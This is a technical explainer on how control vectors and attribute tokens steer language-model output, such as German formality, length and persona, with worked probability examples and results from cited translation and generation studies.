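# Control vectors and attribute tokens: how they steer generated text, and where they fail

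## What are control vectors and attribute tokens?

Control vectors and attribute tokens are small extra inputs that set a property of the text a language model writes, such as its politeness, length or topic. The property is called an *attribute*, and any extra input that specifies the wanted attribute is a *control signal*. A *control vector* is a list of numbers that represents one value of the attribute, such as formal, and stays the same for the whole output. An *attribute token* is a special item in the model's vocabulary that represents the value within the text itself. In both cases, developers train the model on examples that include the signal, so that users can later change the signal to get a different text from the same input.

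English has one word, "you", where German has the formal "Sie" and the informal "du", and the German verb changes with the pronoun. "Give me the telephone!" can therefore become "Geben Sie mir das Telefon!" or "Gib mir das Telefon!". Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, produced both translations with a single system by changing only the control signal. Without a signal, a model still has to choose, and it follows what its training data made likely. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had Google's open model Gemma 3 translate into German with no hint about formality. Among the translations that committed to one form or the other, 78% were formal for call-centre talk and under 11% for casual chat.

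### How a model writes a sentence

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table to find its *embedding*, a list of numbers adjusted during training. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce built a model with a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens and 1,280 numbers in each embedding.

Writing goes one token at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and picks a token. That token joins the text and the next step begins. If x is the input, y the output, y_t the token at step t and y_<t everything written before it, then

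P(y | x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t)

where the product runs over all the steps. The probability of the whole German sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on, always given the English.

Much of this work began on translation systems with two parts, an *encoder* that reads the English and a *decoder* that writes the German. Information passes within and between them as *hidden states*, lists of numbers that the network computes at each position from what it has processed so far. *Attention* lets the decoder draw on the input selectively. At each step, the decoder computes a weight for every encoder hidden state and takes the weighted average, so it can put most of the weight on "telephone" while it writes "Telefon". Most of today's large language models have no separate encoder. Input and output form one sequence, and each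 new token attends to the tokens before it.

Controlled generation adds a single term, the control signal c:

P(y | x, c) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t, c)

The signal appears in every factor, but it matters more in some than in others. In the telephone sentence, it matters mainly for the first word, because after "Geben" German grammar almost forces "Sie". In a long letter, the choice comes up again at every pronoun. Keskar and colleagues used the same formula without an input sentence. Their model learned the probability of a text given only its "control code", their name for an attribute token.

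### Conditional training

A model has to learn what c means, usually through *conditional training*. Developers label each training example with its attribute value and train the model to predict the text given that label. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes this procedure for a chat system, and the same procedure applies to the telephone sentence.

Developers first label existing text. Sennrich and colleagues had 5.58 million pairs of subtitle sentences and no record of which were polite, so they wrote rules to classify them. A German sentence with an informal pronoun or an imperative verb form counted as informal, one with a polite pronoun as polite, and the rest as neutral. The rules treated "Geben Sie" as a polite third-person form, though German grammar books may call it an imperative too. This produced 0.48 million polite pairs and 1.09 million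 informal ones. If an attribute is a matter of degree, developers can divide the scale into ranges. See and colleagues measured how rare the words in each reply were and sorted the replies into ten buckets of equal size, with one label per bucket. At this stage the label only describes existing text, but later it is used to request text with that attribute.

The label then goes into the model together with the text. The model predicts the next German token from the English sentence, the label and the preceding German tokens, which come from a human translation during training and from the model's own output in use. See and colleagues gave each label value an embedding of ten numbers. Simpler encodings can also work. In *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG*, Harrison, Reed and colleagues (2019) had a model describe restaurants in the manner of five personality types.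 When they supplied the type as a vector, it was all zeros except for a single one.

Training adjusts the model's numbers to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, c, y_<t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output, and the sum runs over all of them. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Suppose the human translator wrote "Geben Sie mir das Telefon!". Without a label, the best the model can do is divide the probability between "Gib" and "Geben" according to how often each appears in such sentences. With the label, it can give nearly all the probability to "Geben", which lowers the loss.

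The model learns to use the signal c only because doing so lowers its prediction loss. The loss doesn't measure whether a finished translation is polite. If the labels are mostly noise, or if the input already reveals the attribute, the model can predict the text about as well without c, so training puts little pressure on it to link the two.

At generation time there is no German sentence to label, so the user chooses one of the labels, and the same model writes "Sie" or "du" for the same English input, depending on the label.

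### Where the signal enters

There are three main places to put c.

**The decoder's starting state.** Before it writes anything, the decoder needs a first hidden state, h_0. In a plain model this is the encoder's representation of the English sentence, h_e. To ask for "Sie", developers join the vector for "formal" to the end of it:

h_0 = [h_e; c]

The notation [a; b] means *concatenation*, joining two vectors end to end. If h_e has 500 numbers and c has ten, the decoder starts from a vector of 510 numbers. The decoder receives the signal only once, before the first word, so the hidden states must preserve it if the decoder has to produce "Sie" three clauses later.

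**The decoder's input at every step.** A decoder of this kind takes in the embedding of the previous token at each step. Call it w_t. Developers can join the control vector to that instead:

[w_t; c]

After "Geben", the decoder receives the embedding of "Geben" with the "formal" vector attached. After "Sie", it receives the embedding of "Sie" with the same vector, and so on to the full stop. The method does not need an encoder. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017) applied it to a model without one, and controlled several attributes together by concatenating their embeddings to form c.

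The third option is to change the token sequence without changing the network. Sennrich and colleagues put a special token meaning "polite" or "informal" at the end of the English sentence. The encoder computes a hidden state for it as for any word, and the decoder can attend to that state whenever it chooses a pronoun. Keskar and colleagues instead put a code for the kind of text at the front. See and colleagues mention a variant in which the label replaces the decoder's start symbol. An attribute token also becomes a vector when the model looks up its embedding, so it differs from a control vector in where the vector enters the network.

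This division loosely follows *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020), a survey that sorts methods by which of five parts of the generation process they modify. These are the starting state (called the "external input"), the input at each step (the "sequential input"), the network's internal operations, the output from which it computes its scores, and the training objective. The survey has no separate category for attribute tokens. It places a style token added to the source text under attention, which it treats as part of the output. Goel, Hira and colleagues (2023), who extended the scheme to seven parts for scientific writing, put attribute tokens among the external inputs, next to concatenated vectors. Both classifications are defensible, since the token arrives with the input and affects the text through attention. The three places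 in this division don't cover every method that people have tried. Harrison and colleagues also attached the vector to each item of the encoder's input, which falls somewhere between using a token and changing the decoder.

### The other "control vector"

Since 2023 the same term has had a second meaning, and a reader who searches for it today may well find that one first. vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a widely readable introduction with code, uses "control vector" for something that its author makes in about a minute from a model whose training is over. The recipe is to run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts ("act extremely happy", "act extremely sad"), record the hidden states, and extract from their differences one direction per layer. During generation the program adds that direction to the hidden states. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving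 Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, use the term in this way too. In the notation of *RealControlBench* (2026) the operation at a chosen layer is

h + λv

where h is the hidden state, v the vector and λ a number that sets the strength.

For the German example, the second technique would take a finished translation model, compare its hidden states under formal and informal prompts, and push them towards the formal side as it generates text. The model needs no training on formality labels, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists leaving the model's parameters unchanged as one of the attractions of such methods. The older kind of control vector is useless without training, because the decoder must first learn to connect those ten extra numbers with "Sie". The older method also concatenates the signal,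 which gives it its own positions, while the newer one adds it to numbers that already carry other information. The newer technique has several names, including "representation engineering", which Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) use in their survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. *Activation steering* is the most descriptive name, and it leaves "control vector" free for the signal that a model learns in training.

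### Measuring whether it worked

*Attribute accuracy* is the share of outputs that a classifier, a set of rules or human judges find to have the requested attribute. The choice between "Sie" and "du" can be judged mechanically. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which annotators have marked the formal and informal phrases in pairs of reference translations. A translation counts as formal if it contains at least one formal phrase and no informal ones, and as informal if the reverse is true. Any other translation is unmatched. Accuracy is the share of matched translations that have the requested tone.

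Accuracy is calculated only over matched translations, meaning those that contain a marked phrase. If 70 translations out of 100 contain one and 63 of those are formal as requested, accuracy is 90%, and the other 30 translations are ignored. In a test on this benchmark, Merx and colleagues described a social situation and left the model to infer the register. The metric could score only 72% of the German outputs and 39% of the Japanese. A companion benchmark for grammatical gender is even easier to game, because it passes any translation that contains no word of the wrong gender. Merx and colleagues found that an empty output gets a perfect score.

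Attribute accuracy is not enough on its own, so evaluations also need other measures, such as faithfulness to the input. Under the labelling rules of Sennrich and colleagues, a system that turned every English sentence into "Ich danke Ihnen" ("I thank you") would count as perfectly polite. Developers of real systems have checked for milder versions of this problem from early on. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) reported 70 to 80% accuracy for a politeness token in English-to-Korean translation, and also reported that 43 of 50 sentences kept exactly the same meaning when the politeness setting changed. Harrison and colleagues likewise counted content errors in their restaurant descriptions separately from style.

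Steering can also make text less fluent. See and colleagues tried a second method of control, which raises the scores of rare words as the model writes, to make its replies less bland. At the strongest setting, the measure of word rarity rose from 17% to 72%, and the model answered a remark about studying law with "Oh wow!" followed by gibberish.

A good score for translation quality does not guarantee attribute accuracy either. Scholz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 86 to 87, but its accuracy on requests for formal or informal wording fell by more than 30 points to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), the correlation between formality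 accuracy and COMET was only 0.16. Human ratings of meaning and suitability also diverge, though less often. Native speakers in a study by Merx and colleagues rated each translation for meaning and, separately, for how well it suited its purpose. The two ratings mostly moved together, but they differed by more than 20 points out of 100 on 12% of all items and 21% of those from conversation. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, with the note "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

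## How does a vector joined to the encoder output or decoder input change the text?

A control vector joined to a layer's other inputs shifts the layer's results by the same amount, whatever those inputs are. Most of the method's strengths and weaknesses follow from this.

Besides joining the control vector to the encoder's output, h_0 = [h_e; c], Prabhumoye and colleagues list two other ways of forming the decoder's starting state:

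adding: h_0 = h_e + c

transforming: h_0 = tanh(W_1 h_e + W_2 c + b)

In the second formula, W_1 and W_2 are matrices (tables of weights that training adjusts), b is a list of constants, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. All three methods also work on w_t, the decoder's input at each step.

### A constant push

The next layer multiplies whatever it receives by a matrix W. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of all the incoming numbers, so it splits into a part that comes from h_e and a part that comes from c:

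W[h_e; c] = W_e h_e + W_c c

Here W_e holds the weights for h_e and W_c the weights for c. The second term, W_c c, doesn't depend on h_e, so while the user asks for "formal", it is the same list of numbers for every English sentence and, at the decoder's input, for every step. Most layers already add a list of constants, called a bias, so joining a control vector amounts to giving the layer a different bias for each attribute value. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article on how neural networks take in side information, makes this point for networks that handle images and sound as well as text.

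Suppose a decoder has a single layer that outputs the scores for the next word, and an English sentence gives the German pronoun "Sie" a score of 1.0 and "du" a score of 1.4. The model raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, so "du" gets a probability of 60%. If the user asks for formal German, and training has made W_c c add 2 to the score of "Sie", the scores become 3.0 and 1.4, and "Sie" gets a probability of 83%.

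In another sentence, the rest of the context points to "du" (a child is talking to her brother, say), and "du" scores 5.0. The request still adds 2 to the score of "Sie", but this raises its probability only from 2% to 12%. In both sentences, the request multiplies the odds of "Sie" against "du" by e², or about 7.4. That is enough to make "Sie" the more likely word when the two scores are close, but not when "du" is far ahead.

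In *Incorporating Side Information into Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, Hoang, Haffari and Cohn (2016) interpret the same algebra as a product of two models. If c enters right before the scores, one factor of each word's probability comes from the preceding text and the other from c alone. Either factor can make a word very improbable even if the other favors it, which is roughly how the context suppressed "Sie" in the second sentence.

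Real decoders have more than one layer, with functions such as tanh in between, so the effect of c can depend on the input. Suppose the push adds 1 to a number inside the network. If the number was 0, its tanh rises from 0 to 0.76. If it was 3, its tanh rises only from 0.995 to 0.999, and the layers above receive almost the same value as before. A network can therefore learn to respond to "formal" in sentences that address someone and hardly at all in others, but this difference has to come from the later layers rather than from the joining itself.

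Activation steering has the same algebra. Adding λv to a hidden state h changes the next matrix's output from Wh to Wh + λWv, and the added term λWv is the same for every h.

### Can a long encoder output drown out a short control vector?

Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the control vector c can be "over-shadowed" if it has too few dimensions compared with the encoder output h_e. They recommend giving the two a similar number of dimensions, although this makes the model considerably larger and more computationally intensive.

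The derivation doesn't support this as a general rule. The layer receives W_c c, and training can make the weights in W_c as large as needed. One number is enough for the German example, with c set to 1 for formal and 0 for informal, and a weight of 2 from c to the score of "Sie". An attribute with five values needs at most five numbers, one per value, because each value then selects its own column of W_c, and that column can hold any push. Adding more numbers to c doesn't make any new pushes possible.

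Experiments show that even a short vector can change the text. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg joined 20 numbers for each of six attributes to a 256-number word embedding, so each attribute made up about 5% of the input. When they asked for a personal voice, every generated sentence had one. Harrison and colleagues used a personality vector of just five numbers, and it raised the similarity between the model's restaurant descriptions and the reference texts by more than ten points.

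The warning is partly right about training. Weights usually start out small and random, so if h_e has 500 numbers and c has ten, all of similar size, the part of the sum that comes from h_e is at first about seven times as large as the part from c (the square root of 50). Training has to make up the difference, and it may not do so where the rest of the input already reveals the attribute. A longer c wouldn't fix that. It also wouldn't help in the sentence with the child and her brother, where the push worked as trained but the context outweighed it.

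### Joining, adding or transforming

Adding c to h_e gives W(h_e + c) = Wh_e + Wc, so this too is a constant push. It differs from joining only in that the same matrix multiplies both vectors and c must be the same length as h_e. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe the sum as an averaged representation in which information could get lost. This matters less if c is trained along with W, because training can then find a c that W turns into the right push. Transforming computes W_1 h_e + W_2 c, which is equivalent to joining, and then applies a tanh, which is one more place where the input can change the effect of the signal.

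On this reasoning the three methods should perform about equally, with perhaps a small advantage for transforming. Hoang and colleagues compared them on transcripts of 1,414 TED talks, about four million words. Their model had no encoder. For side information, they summed or averaged the embeddings of each talk's keywords into one vector. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

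| How the keywords enter | Talks from 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keywords | 53.1 | 52.1 | 58.8 |
| Added to the word embedding | 52.9 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Joined to the word embedding | 53.7 | 51.9 | 58.1 |
| Transformed with the word embedding | 53.3 | 51.5 | 57.3 |
| Transformed just before the scores | 51.7 | 50.6 | 55.8 |

At the input, the three methods differ by at most 0.8, and none is best in every case. The clear gain appears in the last row, where the vector is applied at the output instead, and Hoang and colleagues reported results only for transforming there. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite this study as evidence that transforming works best, but the results don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the place. Hoang and colleagues noted that joining the vector at the output would be computationally demanding, because it enlarges the matrix that produces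 a score for every word in the vocabulary. With 18,300 words and 512 numbers per hidden state, that matrix already has 9.4 million weights, and joining a vector of equal length would double that number.

*Feature-wise transformations* suggests why the place where the vector is added would matter more than the method. If a network receives side information only at the bottom, it may have to carry that information unaltered through many layers to where it is used. Keywords mostly make some words more likely and others less likely, so the best place to add them is right beside the scores. The gain also appeared in debates of the European Parliament, where a vector for the topic headline lowered perplexity in English from 36.4 to 33.3. English keywords helped to predict even the French versions of the talks, lowering perplexity from 44.0 to 40.8 on the 2010 set.

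Perplexity on existing text only measures whether the signal helps the model predict that text. Hoang and colleagues did not test whether swapping the keywords changed what the model wrote about.

A fourth method subtracts something first. Chandu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2019), in *My Way of Telling a Story*, had a model write a five-sentence story about five photographs in one of five personas, among them "skeptical and paranoid" and "patriotic". They took chat lines that people had written while playing a persona, turned each line into a vector with a pretrained language model, and averaged the vectors to get a persona vector P. They did the same with ordinary stories to get an average story vector S. Some of their models joined P to the other inputs. Others replaced the context vector z, which is their encoder's output, by

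z − S + P

Subtracting S was meant to remove the usual story style so that the persona could replace it. But S is an average over the whole story dataset, so it is the same for every story, and subtracting it can't remove the style of a particular one. The next layer computes Wz + W(P − S), and its bias could supply or cancel the constant −WS. Adding P − S therefore lets the next layer compute the same functions as adding P.

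According to automatic classifiers, the model that subtracted S from the context matched its persona best for three of the five personas. But it scored lowest of all six models on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written text, with 0.167 against 0.181 for the model that joined P in the same place. Another model made the same subtraction from every word embedding and wrote sentences like "it was a lot of a big". Chandu and colleagues suspected that this had removed features that words need. But subtracting one fixed vector from every embedding preserves the differences between words, so the problem may have more to do with mixing vectors from two unrelated models.

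A bigger problem with the experiment is that no stories written in these personas existed, so Chandu and colleagues assigned personas to the training stories at random, about 8,000 to each. As a result, the ordinary loss did not reward the model for using the label, and only a second loss term, from persona classifiers, could link the label to the text. All five controlled models also received the persona as a separate one-hot vector, whatever else they did with P. Prabhumoye and colleagues conclude from this study that joining keeps the meaning better and subtracting gives a stronger persona. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the test is too indirect to rule out other explanations.

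### Once, or at every step

Most of these experiments used *recurrent* networks, which compute each hidden state from the previous one and the newest token. With a control vector at every step, a simple decoder of this kind computes

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_w w_t + W_c c + b)

and the push W_c c arrives afresh with each word. If c is only part of h_0, it reaches the tenth word by way of nine intermediate states. Suppose, as a rough model that ignores tanh, that each step preserves 90% of what the previous state held of the signal. After 20 words, 12% of a signal given once is left. A signal given at every step builds up instead, to almost nine times its size on entry.

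A trained network can do much better than 90%, however. The recurrent network in these studies is usually an LSTM, which has a *memory cell* in addition to its hidden state. It also has *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the cell's contents and so determine how much of them stays. When a gate is near 1, a signal can survive for a long time.

Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, relied on this to control the length of headlines. They trained on 3.6 million pairs of a news article's first sentence and its headline, and measured length in bytes, which for English text means characters. Their first method, LenInit, gives the length once. It sets the starting memory cell to

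m_0 = length × b_c

where b_c is a learned vector, so a request for 60 bytes starts the cell at twice the values of a request for 30. The LSTM can then learn to subtract something from the cell with every word and to stop when little is left. The second method, LenEmb, does the subtraction outside the network. At every step the decoder receives an embedding of the number of bytes remaining. That signal changes as the text grows, so it isn't a control vector in the strict sense. *Feature-wise transformations* draws the same line in speech generation, between a "global" signal such as the speaker's identity and a "local" one that varies from step to step.

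Both methods worked. In charts by Kikuchi and colleagues, the output lengths cluster around the requested values, while those of an ordinary model vary widely. In one example, they asked for a 30-byte headline about bird flu in Turkey. The nine candidates they list from LenInit were 28 to 32 bytes long, and those from the ordinary model were 32 to 57. Asked for 75 bytes, LenInit wrote "two people tested positive for bird flu in eastern turkey health conference". The headline is complete after 57 bytes, and the last two words bring it to exactly 75 but don't make sense there.

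At 75 bytes, LenEmb's summaries overlapped slightly more with human summaries (26.7 against 25.9 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words), and at 30 bytes the two methods scored about the same. These results don't show whether it is better to supply the length once or at every step, because the methods also differ in whether they supply the total or remaining length and in where it enters the model. *Controllable Length Control Neural Encoder-Decoder via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) added a design that puts the remaining length into the memory cell at every step, which at least helps separate the effect of where the length enters from the effect of when it is supplied.

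Noraset, Liang and colleagues (2016) made a cleaner comparison in *Definition Modeling*. They trained LSTMs to write a word's dictionary definition from its embedding, and tested them on words that had not occurred in training. One model received the embedding only at the start, while another also received it joined to the input at every step. The repetition made perplexity slightly worse (57.4 instead of 56.4) but slightly raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 24.6 to 25.1. When the models had to pick the right word for a given definition, their first choice was correct 18.7% of the time with the repetition and 17.5% without it.

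The constant push explains why so little came of it. In "a narrow stream of water", the words "narrow", "stream" and "water" depend on the word being defined, and "a" and "of" hardly do. A signal that pushes equally hard at every step is too strong for some words or too weak for others, unless the rest of the network compensates. Noraset and colleagues therefore added gates. In simplified form, the push becomes

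W_c(r_t ⊙ c)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and r_t is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes anew at each step from c and its current state. A second gate sets how far the result replaces the old hidden state. Perplexity fell to 50.9 and BLEU rose to 27.0. The gates opened wider for content words than for function words, as intended. For "feminine", the model that received the word once wrote "of or pertaining to the fox", the one with joining wrote "of or pertaining to the human body", and the gated one "having the nature of a woman".

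Multiplication helps because it makes the signal's effect immediately depend on the input. In the German example, suppose that the request for formality also halves the score of "du". In the first sentence, "du" drops from 1.4 to 0.7, and "Sie" gets 91%. In the second, "du" drops from 5.0 to 2.5, and "Sie" gets 62%, compared with 12% from the push alone. The drop is larger in the second sentence because the context there favored "du" more strongly. *Feature-wise transformations* recommends combining multiplication with addition, so that the signal both scales and shifts each number in a layer.

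The story results from Chandu and colleagues don't favour either timing. When the persona was joined, the version that gave it once per sentence, in the context, had the better ROUGE-L score (0.181 against 0.173). When it was subtracted, the other version scored better. All of these results come from short texts. The definitions averaged under seven words and the headlines about 50 bytes, so a signal given once only had to affect a short stretch of text.

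### Several attributes at once

Joining extends easily to more than one attribute. If c consists of one block for each attribute, the push is a sum:

W_c c = W_1 c_1 + W_2 c_2 + … + W_k c_k

Each attribute shifts the first layer's output independently of the others. A pair of attributes that never occurred together in training therefore still produces a sensible shift in that layer, because the model adds the two shifts it learned separately.

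Ficler and Goldberg tested this on 2.8 million sentences from film reviews. They labelled each sentence for length, sentiment, theme (plot, acting, production, effects or other), and whether it was descriptive, personal or by a professional critic. Then they removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, and trained the model again. When asked for this missing combination, the model used "I" or "my" in every sentence, and 82.4% of the sentences were about the plot, compared with 97.8% when it was trained on the full data. The effects of the two attributes therefore combine, with some loss, even when the training data never pairs them.

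With the full data, control of the single attributes looked like this:

| Requested attribute | Share of outputs that had it | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | 100% | presence of "I" or "my" |
| No personal voice | 99.85% | absence of "I" and "my" |
| Theme | 92–99.9%, depending on theme | word lists |
| Descriptive | 85.7% | share of adjectives |
| Not descriptive | 96% | share of adjectives |

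People judged the other two by comparing pairs of sentences. They identified the sentence meant to sound professional in 72.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and told positive from negative in 86.3%.

The attributes with near-perfect scores depend on only a few words. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and the same rule was used to label the training data and grade the output. A constant push works best for raising or lowering the scores of a few words. A professional tone depends on the whole sentence, and its label was less exact, since a critic can write a plain sentence. Ficler and Goldberg also kept only the most probable of the sentences they generated, 3,285 in all, so ordinary sampling might well do worse.

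Ficler and Goldberg also tested the model without generating text, by giving it real sentences with the wrong label and measuring how much worse it predicted them. With correct labels, its perplexity was 23.3. This rose to 27.5 with the wrong label for personal voice, 27.2 for descriptiveness and 25.0 for professional style, but only to 24.3 when positive sentences were labelled negative. A model trained without any labels scored 24.4. The sentiment label evidently had little influence on prediction. One reason may be that they took it from the rating of the whole review, and a favourable review can contain an unfavourable sentence.

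### Does it matter where the vector enters?

Harrison and colleagues compared three ways to supply the personality: an attribute token in the encoder's input, a vector attached to each item of that input, and a vector joined to the decoder's input at every step. They trained on 88,855 examples for the five personalities. The differences between the three methods were tiny. With the personality label alone, the token reached a BLEU score of 49.04 and the decoder vector 49.06, while a model without any signal scored 38.45.

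Harrison and colleagues report a gain of more than 15 points from putting the style in the decoder and dropping a step that re-ranked the outputs of earlier systems. But they measured that gain against those earlier systems, which used other software and settings. Their model without a control signal already scored higher than the best controlled model among the earlier systems (38.45 against 37.66), so very little of the improvement can come from the choice of the decoder.

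The content of the signal made a much larger difference. Besides the personality label, Harrison and colleagues tried 36 yes-or-no settings for particular habits of speech, such as "kind of", exclamation marks or a closing "you see?". With these settings, BLEU for the decoder vector rose from 49.06 to 55.98, and the correlation between the model's use of such markers and their use in the reference texts rose from 0.50 to 0.93. The settings specify which of an extravert's typical habits a given sentence should show, which the label "extravert" leaves open.

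Where the vector was added made more difference in a second task. The model had to contrast two facts about a restaurant, as in "reasonable prices, but it is not child-friendly", and it had fewer than 3,000 training examples with a contrast. Of the contrasts each model attempted, 81% were valid with the decoder vector, 79% with the vector on each input item and 74% with the token. The model with the vector on each input item attempted more contrasts than the one with the decoder vector, so both produced about the same number of valid ones, roughly 383 in 500 test cases, compared with 323 for the token. Harrison and colleagues recommend the decoder vector for large datasets and the vector on each input item for small ones.

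### When the encoder output already contains the style

Joining a control vector can fail in *style transfer*, where a model rewrites a text in another style and developers have no paired texts to train it on. The simplest training task is then to reproduce the input. The encoder reads an informal sentence, the decoder receives h_e with the vector for "informal", and the target is the same informal sentence. But h_e already encodes the informal style, so W_c can stay close to zero. If it does, the model copies the sentence unchanged when a user later asks for "formal".

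Fu and colleagues (2018) responded by trying to remove the style from h_e. As Prabhumoye and colleagues describe it, a small classifier predicts the style from the encoder's output, and training penalises the encoder whenever the prediction is correct. If this works, h_e retains only the content. The decoder then has to get the style from c, which makes c useful for prediction again.

Lample, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found in *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting* that this separation is unnecessary, and that such training doesn't reliably achieve it. Even when the original classifier had failed, a new one trained afterwards on the encoder's output could still recover the attribute. They changed the training task instead. Their model first rewrites an informal sentence as a formal one, then learns to restore the original from its own rewrite and the label "informal". Because the rewrite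 has the wrong style, the label gives the decoder information that h_e lacks, so making W_c large can reduce the training loss.

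## How does a token placed before the input change the text?

An attribute token changes the text through attention. The model computes the token's weight at each position from the surrounding words, so the same token can matter a great deal where German needs "Sie" or "du" and hardly at all at "Telefon". A joined control vector, by contrast, shifts the next layer's results by the same amount at every position. The token's drawback is that it shares a fixed amount of attention with the words of the text.

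### From vocabulary entry to attention

To create an attribute token, such as one for "polite", developers add a row to the embedding table. The row starts out as random numbers, and training adjusts it like any word's row. The network itself stays as it was.

Each layer contains several attention *heads*, and each head computes its own weighted average. A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To compute its output at position i, it multiplies the query q_i with each key k_j number by number and adds up the results (the dot product, q_i·k_j). It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length d and turns these scores into weights that add up to one:

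a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_i·k_r / √d)

The output is the average of all the values with these weights. A control token c at the front adds one more item to this average. If α is the weight that position i gives to the token, only 1 − α is left for everything else, and every other weight shrinks by that same factor. The output becomes

(1 − α) · (content average) + α · v_c

where v_c is the control token's value vector, and the content average is what the head would compute from the other tokens alone.

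Suppose an attention head at some position puts 50% of its weight on "telephone", 30% on "Give" and 20% on "me". If the token placed before the input receives 40% of the weight, the weights on the three words fall to 30%, 18% and 12%. The head's output moves towards v_c, but the weights on "telephone" and "Give" are still in the ratio 5 to 3.

α depends on the tokens' scores. If n other tokens all have the same score and the control token's score is higher by s, then α = e^s / (e^s + n). With 20 other tokens, α is about 5% when s = 0 and about 50% when s = 3. With 200 other tokens, α is only about 9% when s = 3.

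Because the attention weight α depends on the query, the token's influence can vary from word to word. Attention produces this effect without the gates that Noraset and colleagues had to add to their dictionary model.

The formula also means that, within one head, the token can't make "Give" count for more than "telephone" if it didn't already. It can only pull the output towards v_c, and a strong pull leaves less of the content. Training can soften this trade-off by making v_c large, so that a small α is enough. A joined vector, by contrast, takes nothing away from the other inputs.

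In a model without a separate encoder, v_c is also the same for every text as long as the control token comes first, because the model computes each position using only that token and the ones before it.

But these limits apply only to one head in one layer. After the first layer, the hidden states of the words contain some of v_c, so their queries and keys can differ between "polite" and "informal". Heads in later layers can therefore give different weights to the same words.

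### Politeness and language tokens in translation

A model might depend on the token so much that it translates badly without it, or it might add pronouns to sentences that don't need any because the user asked for politeness. Sennrich and colleagues designed their training data to prevent both. On each pass through the data, they attached the token to only half of the sentences labelled polite or informal, chosen at random. They also attached a random politeness token to half of the neutral sentences, so that the model would learn to ignore it in sentences that address nobody.

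They tested the model on 2,000 subtitle sentences that contained a form of "you" in English, and classified the German output with their labelling rules:

| Token | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| "Polite" | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| "Informal" | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
| Same as the human translation | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |

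The "polite" token raised the share of polite translations from 18% to 86%. BLEU fell in that case because most of the human translations were informal. When the token matched the politeness of the human translation, BLEU rose by 3.2 points, a large gain for a change mostly in pronouns and verb forms. The precaution against extra pronouns also worked. In a random sample of 2,000 subtitles, 1,385 translations were neutral without a token and 1,386 were neutral with the "polite" token.

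The token did not always change the translation. "You foolish boy" became "Du dummer Junge" at every setting, since hardly anyone would combine those words with "Sie". In the formula, the content average already favors "du" too strongly for α · v_c to reverse it.

Politeness is harder to control in English-to-Korean translation, because it affects Korean verb endings and often vocabulary and sentence structure too. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* reports 70 to 80% accuracy, based on 30 correct sentences out of 44 with the formal setting and 35 with the informal one. With so few sentences, the difference between the two settings may well be chance.

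SYSTRAN's engineers also found that the politeness token sometimes appeared in the translation. Their system had a limited vocabulary, and when the decoder produced the symbol for an unknown word, a separate step replaced that symbol with the source token that had received the most attention, which was sometimes the politeness token. This error had little to do with how well the model had learned politeness. The engineers planned to avoid it by feeding the politeness setting directly into the decoder's representation of the sentence, which amounts to replacing the token with a control vector.

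A token can also determine nearly all the words in a sentence, not just the few that change with politeness. Google Translate supported more than 100 languages, and a separate model for every pair would have meant about 10,000 models. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Johnson, Schuster and colleagues instead trained a single model on several pairs at once and put a token for the target language at the start of each source sentence. They didn't label the source language, because the model could almost always identify it from the words.

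A single model with 255 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) handled 12 language pairs and scored on average 5.6% lower on BLEU than 12 separate models with 3 billion parameters in total. Enlarging the shared model to 650 million parameters reduced the gap to 2.5%.

The token also worked for pairs that the model had never seen together. After training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, the model could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish when the token asked for it:

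| Method for Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token alone, trained on two pairs | 21.6 |
| Token alone, trained on four pairs | 24.8 |
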